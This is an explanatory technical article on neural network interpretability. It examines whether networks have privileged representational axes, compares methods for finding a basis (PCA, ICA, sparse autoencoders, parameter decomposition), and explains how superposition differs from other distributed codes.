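Khosla and Williams used this score on early and late layers of convolutional image classifiers. Networks trained from different random starting weights matched best in their original coordinates, and the match weakened gradually as the researchers rotated one network's coordinates. They saw the same decline between two different architectures and between networks trained on different sets of images.

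These results are consistent with those of Brown and colleagues, because two networks can share their axes more than chance predicts and still be far from having the same neurons. The baselines also differ, since a rotation changes only the axes of the learned representation, whereas a comparison with untrained networks changes the representation as well.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found axes that were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring for whatever reads from them.

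*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks, like brains, contain neurons selective for particular classes, although the networks have no information about why those classes matter to people. The importance of faces or food to humans may therefore not be why brains have axes for them. The paper also considers whether such axes exist because they help a network perform well when its nonlinear functions act on individual neurons.

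### Language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. One family, Mamba, is not a transformer. The researchers averaged each sentence's residual stream vectors over its tokens, leaving out the first token because its activations were often orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the results.

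The comparison between models used responses to 627 sentences. It paired one small model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a second copy of itself trained from a different random start. The average native score was 0.27, and the average random score was 0.25. The difference is small, but the native score was higher in all 12 pairs. The two copies of Pythia-160M had a higher native score, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs. The shared axes therefore do not depend on a shared architecture. However, a correlation of 0.27 means that a coordinate accounts for only about 7 percent of the variance in its match.

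They next compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. The target variables were the responses of voxels, small volumes of tissue, in the regions that process language. Random rotation reduced the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and lowered it for all 12 models in both. The scores are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even the most reliable voxels responded quite differently when a person read the same sentences in another session, with average correlations of 0.089 and 0.131.

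The result for the second brain experiment also depends on how the researchers chose matches. It became marginal when they allowed only positive correlations. They traced this to the later layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all the coordinates tend to move together.

The last five targets were linguistic properties. Three covered whether an invented word had the right ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a statement put a thing in the right category (caterpillars among insects rather than gems). The other two were people's ratings of words, one for how strongly a word evokes senses such as sight and smell, and the other for emotional qualities such as pleasantness.

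| Target | Native score minus random score | Models with a higher native score | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The main strength of these results is their consistency, although seven of the 12 models are different sizes of GPT-2 or Mamba and so are not fully independent. All 12 are also small by current standards.

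The optimal rotation beat the native basis for every model on every target. In an analysis of all the language voxels in the brain data, the random, native and optimal scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. The native axes therefore achieved about a third of the best rotation's improvement over random axes. De Varda and colleagues report that the native basis falls much further short for the other targets. They call the axes "partially canonical", meaning better than arbitrary ones but far from the best available.

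The search for the optimal score can choose a different rotation for each target, while the native basis is the same for all of them. To check whether this gives the optimal score an unfair advantage, the researchers fitted one rotation to all the linguistic targets together, and no score changed by more than 0.015. This is not very surprising, because the targets contain only 23 variables and the models have many hundreds of dimensions, enough to give each variable its own axis.

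When the target is a single label, a rotation can reach the optimal score just by pointing one axis along the direction that best predicts the label. The gap then measures how much better the best weighted sum of all coordinates predicts the label than the best single coordinate does. A large gap shows that the information is spread over many coordinates, but it does not show that the network uses the optimal axes. The search also relies on the labels, so it cannot find features that nobody has thought to label.

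De Varda and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum of the coordinates to predict each linguistic property, and used kurtosis to measure how concentrated the weights were on a few coordinates. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than in random rotations. This might reduce interference between features, but the researchers did not test that. They fitted the weights rather than taking them from the model, so its later layers may read the same properties differently.

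Training produces most of the preference for the native axes. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models in five sizes at 29 points in training. Before training, the native score exceeded the random score by an average of 0.003, not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end, the difference was 0.014, and it had grown most after about 60 billion tokens. Adam is one possible cause, as it is for the outliers. Residual coordinates might also inherit their responses from MLP neurons, if a few neurons provide most of what a coordinate receives. The researchers leave this idea for later work.

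They also note that the native basis is much closer to optimal in vision networks and sensory areas of the brain than in language models. They suggest that in language, one vector has to represent grammar, meaning and context at once, which leaves less room for separate axes. Another explanation is that convolutional networks have a basis favoured by the architecture, which the residual stream lacks. Running the same test on the MLP activations of language models would help distinguish between the two explanations.

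### Why special axes need not have single meanings

The experiments support three claims that people often confuse: that a network's function depends on its basis, that similar axes recur in other networks, and that the axes are interpretable. Any one of these can be true of a network without the others. The classifiers that Brown and colleagues rotated depended on their axes, but separate training runs produced different axes. A transformer's function doesn't depend on the basis of its residual stream, but the stream's axes recur across models and match linguistic properties slightly better than random axes do. Recurring axes aren't necessarily interpretable. Khosla and Williams found axes that recur more than expected by chance, but noted that most hidden neurons have no meaning that researchers can identify.

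Even all three claims together would not show that each neuron has one meaning. Suppose the 1,000 neurons in the earlier example are grouped in pairs. In each pair, one neuron's activation is 0.8 times feature 1 plus 0.6 times feature 2, and the other's is −0.6 times feature 1 plus 0.8 times feature 2. Every neuron is then polysemantic, because it responds to two unrelated features. But each feature still has a neuron that correlates with it at 0.8, so the native score is 0.8, compared with a random score of about 0.1 and an optimal score of 1. The layer would therefore pass the rotation test easily.

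The experiments allow for neurons that represent more than one concept. Bau and colleagues found that one neuron could qualify as a detector for several concepts, and they kept only the highest-scoring label. De Varda and colleagues state that a privileged axis need not represent a single feature, because they test only whether it carries more information about the target than a random direction does.

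## Searching for a basis other than the neurons

Finding the rotations that outperformed the native axes of language models required labels. An unsupervised search instead scores directions without labels, using a numerical measure such as variance or sparsity, and keeps the ones that score best. The result is informative only if the network's features also score well on that measure.

### Principal components and singular vectors

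Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a rotated basis whose directions are ordered by variance. The first is the direction along which the readouts vary most over a dataset, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. PCA computes this basis from the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

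Suppose a two-dimensional layer holds two independent features at right angles, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance matrix is then the identity. The readout along a direction at angle θ from feature 1 is cos θ times feature 1 plus sin θ times feature 2, and its variance is cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1 at every angle. Because PCA selects directions by their variance, it cannot distinguish the features from mixtures of them.

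With variances of 4 and 1, PCA would find both features, but only because they are perpendicular. If two features of equal variance lie 45 degrees apart, the first principal component falls midway between them and matches neither. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, illustrates this with music and a voice recorded by two microphones. Each sound produces its own direction in the recordings, and neither has to be the direction of greatest variance.

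PCA is still useful for preparing the data. An analyst can use it to discard directions with almost no variance and then whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that every remaining direction has variance 1. Whitening also makes independent features perpendicular, so only a rotation is left to find. The covariance can't determine that rotation, because whitened data always produce the tie described above.

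A related technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), works on a weight matrix and needs no data. It rewrites the matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation. Each axis gives a direction that the matrix reads from, a direction it writes to, and a singular value that measures how much it amplifies the input along that axis. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses SVD to study attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Beyond Components* (2025) extends it to the matrices in MLPs by treating each learned constant as an extra weight. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists other applications, including one that traces how heads pass information to each other through a few singular directions.

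SVD can also leave the choice of basis open. If two singular values are equal, their directions can be rotated together without changing the matrix, and for an identity matrix every basis of perpendicular directions is equally valid. A large singular value shows that the matrix would amplify vectors in a certain direction, which is irrelevant if the activation vectors never point that way. In an MLP, each decomposition covers only one weight matrix and leaves out the nonlinear function between the matrices.

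### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the shape of the distribution to choose between otherwise equally good bases. A mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA searches for the directions whose readouts are least Gaussian. One measure of how far a readout is from Gaussian is kurtosis, calculated here for a single readout over many inputs rather than across the coordinates of one vector.

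Suppose each of the two features is 0 on 90 percent of inputs and otherwise equally likely to be √10 or −√10. The variance is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the covariance matrix is still the identity. The kurtosis is 0.1 × 100 = 10. At an angle θ, the readout's kurtosis is 3 + 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

| Angle from feature 1 | Variance | Kurtosis if the features are sparse | Kurtosis if the features are Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
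| 0° (feature 1) | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 22.5° | 1 | 8.25 | 3 |
| 45° | 1 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 90° (feature 2) | 1 | 10 | 3 |

Searching for the highest kurtosis finds the features if they are sparse, but not if they are Gaussian, because every direction then has the same kurtosis. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the general condition that ICA can recover independent components only if at most one of them is Gaussian. Even then, ICA doesn't determine their order, sign or scale.

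Some older methods look for sparsity directly and give nearly the same result. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) describes several of them as whitening followed by a choice of rotation. One of these, quartimax, maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all the readouts, which on whitened data is the same as maximising total kurtosis. Varimax maximises the variance of the squared readouts, which gives the same answer on whitened data.

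ICA assumes that features are independent, combine linearly and do not outnumber the dimensions. Features of text are often not independent, since a topic and its vocabulary occur together. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) points out that if there are fewer features than dimensions, some ICA components contain only noise. It applied ICA to Llama 3 70B and found, for example, a component whose top words were about grammar.

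ICA can also be difficult to fit in practice. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted it to a million residual stream vectors per layer in GPT-2 Small and two models with about 2 billion parameters. The standard algorithm reached an acceptable solution in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. They raised this to 10 by dividing each vector by its length, which limits the influence of a few very large vectors, and by accepting a fit once 95 percent of its components had settled. An accepted layer can therefore still contain unsettled components, which need separate treatment.

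### The Local Interaction Basis

Researchers can also choose a basis by how the next layer responds to it. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, developed at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and is designed to find a basis in which features in neighbouring layers have few strong interactions.

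1. Apply PCA to each layer's activations, drop the directions with almost no variance, and whiten the rest.
2. Start near the output and work backwards. For many inputs, calculate how much a small change along each direction in one layer would change each feature in the next. These rates of change form a Jacobian matrix for each input.
3. Stack the Jacobians and apply SVD. Rotate the layer to the resulting directions, drop those with almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by their effect.

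Suppose PCA can't separate two features because they have equal variance, and the next layer triples the first and copies the second. That layer's singular values are 3 and 1, so the method recovers both features. If the layer only copies both, its singular values are equal and the method still can't separate them.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the method with PCA, mainly by removing the weakest interactions and counting how many a network needed. In five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new basis contained about 3 irrelevant features in the middle layer, versus 14 for PCA. The new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA across attention in all five transformers, but across the MLP it needed fewer in only three. Its features were not consistently easier to interpret than PCA's.

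It did better in five small image classifiers, where it needed fewer interactions in every layer. It also isolated one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The animal or vehicle label explained only 54 percent of the variance along this direction. To check the interpretation, the researchers set each image's value along the direction to the average for its correct category, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. The network therefore uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, although the direction may have other uses.

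The method did not make language models easier to understand. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found very similar ones. Most other directions were hard to interpret. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its moderate responses. In both the new basis and the PCA basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, and they found no separate modules. A much smaller language model, TinyStories-1M, had consistently sparser interactions in the new basis, but its features were no more interpretable.

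Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the limit on the number of features was wrong for language models. Apollo Research (2024) explains in its summary of *The Local Interaction Basis* that the team left out superposition because it wanted to start with the simplest theory and try something different from other groups. The failure fits superposition but doesn't establish it, since the researchers had not proved that their rotation gives the sparsest interactions, and they calculated Jacobians for GPT-2 on only 500 sequences.

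### Dictionaries with more entries than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn more directions than the layer has dimensions. In its basic form, it turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths f, and then into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and each usually has length 1. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average over many inputs of

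|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, which drives most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions, including the one in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), fix the average number of active entries instead.

A larger dictionary is a different hypothesis from a rotation. A rotated basis reconstructs every vector perfectly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish a good rotation from a bad one. A larger dictionary allows many descriptions of the same vector, and the method relies on the assumption that a sparse one is correct. In the triangle code, for example, the vector for features 1 and 2 together is (0.5, 0.87). The strengths (1, 1, 0) produce it, but so do (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2). Their totals are 2, 5 and 8, so the penalty is lowest for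 (1, 1, 0), which is the correct description.

The sparsity penalty can also favour a wrong dictionary. If the dictionary gains a fourth direction along (0.5, 0.87), the same vector needs only one entry with strength 1, and the total strength falls from 2 to 1. If the two features often occur together, training encourages an SAE with room for this entry to learn it, even if the network uses the features separately. Low reconstruction error shows that the dictionary preserves most of the information in the activations, and sparsity shows that it needs few entries at a time, but neither shows that later layers use those entries.

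Errors in the reconstructed activations can also greatly affect the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an SAE with 16 million entries for one layer of GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10 percent of its training compute.

A transcoder is a similar network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its entries describe a step of the computation rather than a single layer's contents. But it is a substitute with its own, usually wider, architecture, and it may produce the right output by a different method than the MLP does. The number of entries it uses also doesn't show how many features the network has. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged their transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number in use grew almost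 in proportion.

Training large dictionaries takes a lot of compute. According to Liu and Han, training Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20 percent as much compute as training GPT-3. They found that SAE directions are less Gaussian than random ones, although SAEs aren't explicitly trained for this, and that ICA recovers many of the same directions. ICA was also competitive with public SAEs at predicting labels from a few directions, and better at changing one concept without disturbing others when they altered a small or medium number of directions. ICA is therefore reasonable to try first, but the comparison can't show that a layer has few enough features for ICA to find them all.

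### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into parts so that only a few are needed on any input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It estimates from gradients how much each part matters on an input, keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked parts, and trains them to reproduce the original output. A penalty also keeps the parts simple. Each part is as large as the whole network, which makes APD impractical beyond very small models.

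*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these parts with much smaller ones. SPD splits a weight matrix into a sum of matrices uvᵀ, each reading along one direction, v, and writing along another, u. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so SPD can represent computation in superposition.

For every input, small auxiliary networks assign each term an importance g between 0 and 1. SPD multiplies the term by a random number between g and 1, so a term with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 may be kept, weakened or removed. Training pushes the terms to add up to the original weights and the randomly weakened network to give the original output, while keeping the importances small.

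The random weakening matters because two terms may cancel each other. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it, so SPD has to mark both as important. Random weakening also discourages SPD from splitting one mechanism into many specialised copies, because copies marked as unimportant would often stay partly on and distort the output.

In toy models of superposition with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10, SPD found one term per feature, with the correct direction and almost exactly the correct length. APD's terms were about 10 percent too short. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the 5-feature model, SPD added two terms for it, which is the minimum for a two-dimensional identity. APD failed on this model. The two methods also gave different results for the output weights of a network that approximates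 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD split them into about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD found 50 terms that act together as one part. SPD's result moved towards one term per function when its importance penalty was too high, so the number of parts can depend on the settings.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant terms that does the most damage when weakened, and trains the decomposition against it. The decomposition used about 10,000 terms, of which 205 were active on an average token. The number of terms in use barely changed across an eightfold range in the number available, unlike in the transcoders.

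VPD found a pair of terms, one for queries and one for keys, that produces attention to the previous token across several heads. Researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single head. Removing the query term sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query terms changed the average attention very little.

The description of the whole model is much less exact. With only the important terms, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training compute. The search for damaging combinations found severe failures when run for more steps, with the divergence from the original output rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. Some terms marked as unimportant therefore matter in combination. VPD gave a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage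 disappeared when the researchers gave both the same training objective.

Results from Cao and colleagues give reason to doubt that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready" for large models, as the team says in a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models. They then gave a language model five text examples, four on which one term was active and one on which a different term was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

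| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| ASPD, the method of Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |

ASPD ties each term to one feature of a sparse autoencoder and trains the terms to reproduce the matrix's output. VPD relies on the model's final output, which may be too indirect a signal when many layers follow. But adding ASPD's local objective to VPD improved these scores only slightly, so the indirect signal can't be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues also ran VPD on single matrices, whereas its designers had decomposed a whole model at once. The comparison shows a problem with scaling VPD in this setting, but doesn't establish that VPD would fail if trained differently.

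### Which method to try first

If a layer is expected to have more features than dimensions (superposition), PCA, ICA and the Local Interaction Basis can't find all of them, because these methods return at most one direction per dimension. They may still find some important features with little compute. An analyst who doesn't know how many features to expect can start with ICA, then train an SAE if the ICA directions leave too much unexplained.

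An analyst who understands the task may not need a broad search. For modular addition, there is a mathematical reason to test a Fourier basis, which is made of waves of different frequencies. If the analyst can name the variables but not the directions that hold them, they can learn a rotation by intervening on those variables.

| Site and task | Method to try first | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | Read the neurons | Train an SAE if many are polysemantic |
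| An MLP's step from input to output | Transcoder | Compare its account with the original weights |
| Residual stream, features unknown | ICA, or an existing SAE | Train a larger dictionary where ICA explains too little |
| Small network, no more features than dimensions | PCA to remove unused directions, then ICA | Local Interaction Basis, to study links between layers |
| Weights of one attention head | SVD | Check which directions real inputs use |
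| Behaviour spread over several heads | Parameter decomposition, in a small model | Remove the proposed terms and measure attention |
| Task with known variables | Coordinates suggested by the task | Learn a rotation by intervention |

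## Telling superposition from other distributed codes

Rotation and superposition both spread each feature over many neurons, so an analyst can rarely tell them apart by looking at single neurons. Neuroscientists and AI researchers call any such code distributed, in contrast to a local code, where one neuron stands for one thing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracted features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes superposition as one type of distributed representation.

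### Four codes for coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated the range from local to distributed codes with coloured shapes and neurons that are either on or off. Olah reuses his four examples. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, giving 16 possible objects.

A local code has 16 neurons, one for each object. A semi-local code has eight, one for each of the four colours and four shapes, so a green square turns on the "green" neuron and the "square" neuron. In a semi-distributed code, the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. Green might turn on neurons A and B, and square D and E, but each of these neurons also helps represent other colours or shapes. A highly distributed code needs only four neurons, because four on-off values have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. No neuron in this code stands for a colour or a shape.

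Olah argues that the codes Thorpe named mix two strategies, composition and superposition, rather than falling along a single scale as the names suggest. Composition describes an object by several features that can combine, such as a colour and a shape. Superposition represents more features than there are neurons.

| Code | Neurons for 16 objects | Composition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
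| Local | 16 | No | No |
| Semi-local | 8 | Yes | No |
| Semi-distributed | Fewer than 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Highly distributed | 4 | No | Yes |

Rotation, which Olah treats as a third and trivial sense of "distributed", doesn't appear in the table because on-off neurons can't demonstrate it.

The codes also differ in which sets of objects a later neuron can pick out with a weighted sum and a threshold. In the local code, it can pick out any set, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. In the semi-local code, it can't pick out that set. The weights for black and circle would have to sum to more than the threshold, and so would the weights for white and triangle, so all four would sum to more than twice the threshold. But the weights for black and triangle must sum to at most the threshold, and so must the weights for white and circle, so the same four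 can sum to at most twice the threshold. However, in the semi-local code, one weight from the "green" neuron covers every green shape, including shapes that were never green in training.

### Why composition and superposition compete

Olah counts states to explain why a layer must trade the ability to combine features against the number of features it can represent. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ states, so n can't be larger than m. If only one feature occurs at a time, each needs one state, and the layer can represent up to 2ᵐ features, although reading them out requires a nonlinear function.

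Sparsity allows a mixture of the two. A hundred features that combine freely need 100 on-off neurons. If at most two features are active at once, there are only 5,051 possible combinations (1 + 100 + 4,950), and 13 neurons have enough states (8,192) to tell them apart. The combinations that never occur leave what Olah calls "holes", which the layer can use for other features.

A code can have enough states without later layers being able to read them. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the readout. If a single linear map must read every feature to within a fixed error, the number of dimensions needed grows almost as the square of the number of features active at once. If a decoder searches for a sparse explanation of each vector, and the feature directions are suitable, the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to the number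 of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. Under either readout, it grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. These results cover storing features, not computing new ones from them.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to find out when superposition appears. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

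h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product with each of these directions. Training adjusts W and the constants b to minimise the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by that feature's importance. Because the researchers chose the features, they could see exactly how many the network stored, which is impossible in an ordinary trained network.

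With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version of the model without the ReLU always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it stored extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. At first it arranged them in antipodal pairs, where two features point in opposite directions along one dimension.

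Shi and colleagues calculate when such a pair is worthwhile. Suppose each feature has strength 1 with probability p and is otherwise absent. The pair shares one number, feature 1 minus feature 2. A ReLU of this number recovers feature 1, and a ReLU of its negative recovers feature 2. Errors occur only when both features are present, because the shared number is then 0 and both are read as absent. This has probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing feature 1 alone and always reading feature 2 as absent gives an expected squared error of p. The pair therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half. For p = 0.05, its error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for storing feature 1 alone.

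The ReLU is essential here because even the best linear readout of the shared number explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

A ReLU removes negative interference, but b has to handle positive interference. A negative b cuts off small false readings but also weakens the true ones. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features to show why sparsity makes this compromise worthwhile. As the sparsity S approaches 1, nearly all of the loss comes from inputs with at most one active feature, so errors on inputs with several active features have little effect on training.

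### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Elhage and colleagues measure how far a feature shares its direction with others by its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature. The denominator adds up the squared readouts of all the features along its direction. For directions of length 1:

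| Arrangement | Dot products with the other features | Denominator | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal features | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Three directions at 120° | −1/2, −1/2 | 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron (four in three dimensions) | −1/3, three times | 1 + 3/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon (five in two dimensions) | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 5/2 | 2/5 |

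The dimensionalities in each arrangement add up to the number of dimensions it occupies. In a triangle, for example, three features with a dimensionality of 2/3 each add up to 2. Shi and colleagues note that the total for a layer can never exceed its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity in a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and found that the dimensionalities clustered at fractions like these. They suspect that this tidy geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

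Because the formula uses only lengths and dot products, both features in the 45-degree rotated code still have a dimensionality of 1.

However, a low value can also occur without superposition. Two features 45 degrees apart in a plane each have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, the same as in the triangle, even though there are no more features than dimensions. Missing a feature can also raise the calculated value. An analyst who has found only two of the triangle's three directions would calculate 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 for each.

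### Four tests

These results suggest four questions to ask about a layer:

1. Does it hold more independently usable features than it has dimensions? A feature is usable if one fixed readout recovers its strength to a stated accuracy, and independent if its strength can change while the others stay the same.
2. Do the features' directions overlap?
3. Does the error in reading them rise when they occur together?
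4. Could an invertible linear map give every feature its own coordinate?

| Code in two dimensions | More features than dimensions | Overlap | Error rises together | Invertible map separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, rotated by 45° | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two features, 45° apart | No | Yes | Not with the best linear readout | Yes |
| Three sparse features at 120° | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

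The fourth question separates the triangle from the other two codes, and the difference can be measured with R², the share of a feature's variance that a readout explains. A bound that Shi and colleagues give for linear readouts implies that the R² values of uncorrelated features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. For the triangle, the average R² therefore can't exceed 2/3. If a layer seems to hold more features than it has dimensions, and the R² values of linear probes for them add up to more than the number of dimensions, those features are correlated.

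Overlap is weaker evidence of superposition. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports networks that learned codes with shared neurons even though they had fewer features than neurons. The paper suggests that training finds such codes because there are many more of them than codes without overlap. In a large layer, the overlaps may also be too small to notice. With 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, geometry guarantees only that some pair has a dot product of at least 0.036, which is about 2 degrees from a right angle. Small errors in the estimated directions could hide an overlap of that size.

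The third test can fail when features are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model to record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. It gave related words such as "December" and "Christmas" similar directions, so each word helped reconstruct the other. In 81 percent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the model reconstructed that word better than when it appeared alone. The ReLU and a negative constant suppressed false readings in passages that contained the related words but not "Beatles". Errors can therefore fall when superposed features occur together, so an analyst should also test combinations that are unusual in the training data.

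Evidence from trained language models usually answers only some of the four questions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found three neurons whose sum separated one compound word almost perfectly from other word pairs, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. The paper interprets this as superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that the study did not try to show that there were more features than neurons. They add that the neurons might instead represent finer features that occur together in the compound word.

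### What counts as one feature

The first test depends on which properties the analyst counts. In Thorpe's local code, a linear probe can read "green" by adding up the activations of the four neurons for green objects. Probes can read the other colours and the shapes in the same way, so 24 probes are perfectly accurate on 16 neurons. But the code has no superposition, because "green" can't change unless one of the green objects does. Olah makes a related point about "red", that a successful probe does not show that the code has a feature for the property it reads.

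Properties that exclude one another cause a similar problem. Suppose the three directions of the triangle stand for three options, exactly one of which is always present. Multiplying the readout along a direction by 2/3 and adding 1/3 then gives exactly 1 for the option that is present and 0 for the others. The third value always follows from the other two, so two dimensions are enough to represent all three without error. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls overlap structural when features share a subspace because their relationships matter, and gives the features of a hand game as an example. Treating such features as independent directions would discard those relationships.

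Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature, but mostly meant a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This definition would rule out "green" as a feature in the local code if a larger network kept the 16 objects separate. It is hard to apply because the analyst rarely has the larger network to check. A claim that a layer has more features than dimensions therefore needs to state which properties it counts as features, which readout it allows and how accurate that readout must be.

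### Days on a circle

Some features may occupy several dimensions and not reduce to simpler features. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) looked for features of this kind. The paper calls a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or if it splits into parts that are never active together, such as separate features for French and German text. A continuous circle doesn't split in either way. Its coordinates aren't independent, because a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, whichever way the axes are turned.

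Real activations are noisy, so the researchers replaced this all-or-nothing definition with two scores. The first is the least information that the two parts share under any rotation. The second is the largest fraction of points that can be projected close to zero while the feature is active. An irreducible feature scores high on the first and low on the second.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE directions that were similar or active on the same tokens, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the reconstructions had the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another.

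They then tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly. They moved the activation vector's position on the circle to that of a different day, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted Mistral's answer towards the correct answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 also had a weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly, so finding the circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

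An analyst who treats the days as seven features will find seven overlapping directions in a plane. If they are evenly spaced, each has a dimensionality of 2/7, the same as each of seven superposed features would have. The sum of the Monday and Wednesday directions points at Tuesday, which is an error if the days are separate features but a natural average if the circle represents one variable. A token such as "Monday" names only one day, so ordinary text offers few chances to run the third test.

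Prieto and colleagues show that circles can have different causes. In their Wikipedia data, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", and their toy model arranged the twelve month words in a circle. Several months can occur in one passage, so the months are separate features, although their directions overlap. A linear decoder still recovered them with an R² of 0.98 because the model could use the correlations between them. The researchers call this linear superposition.

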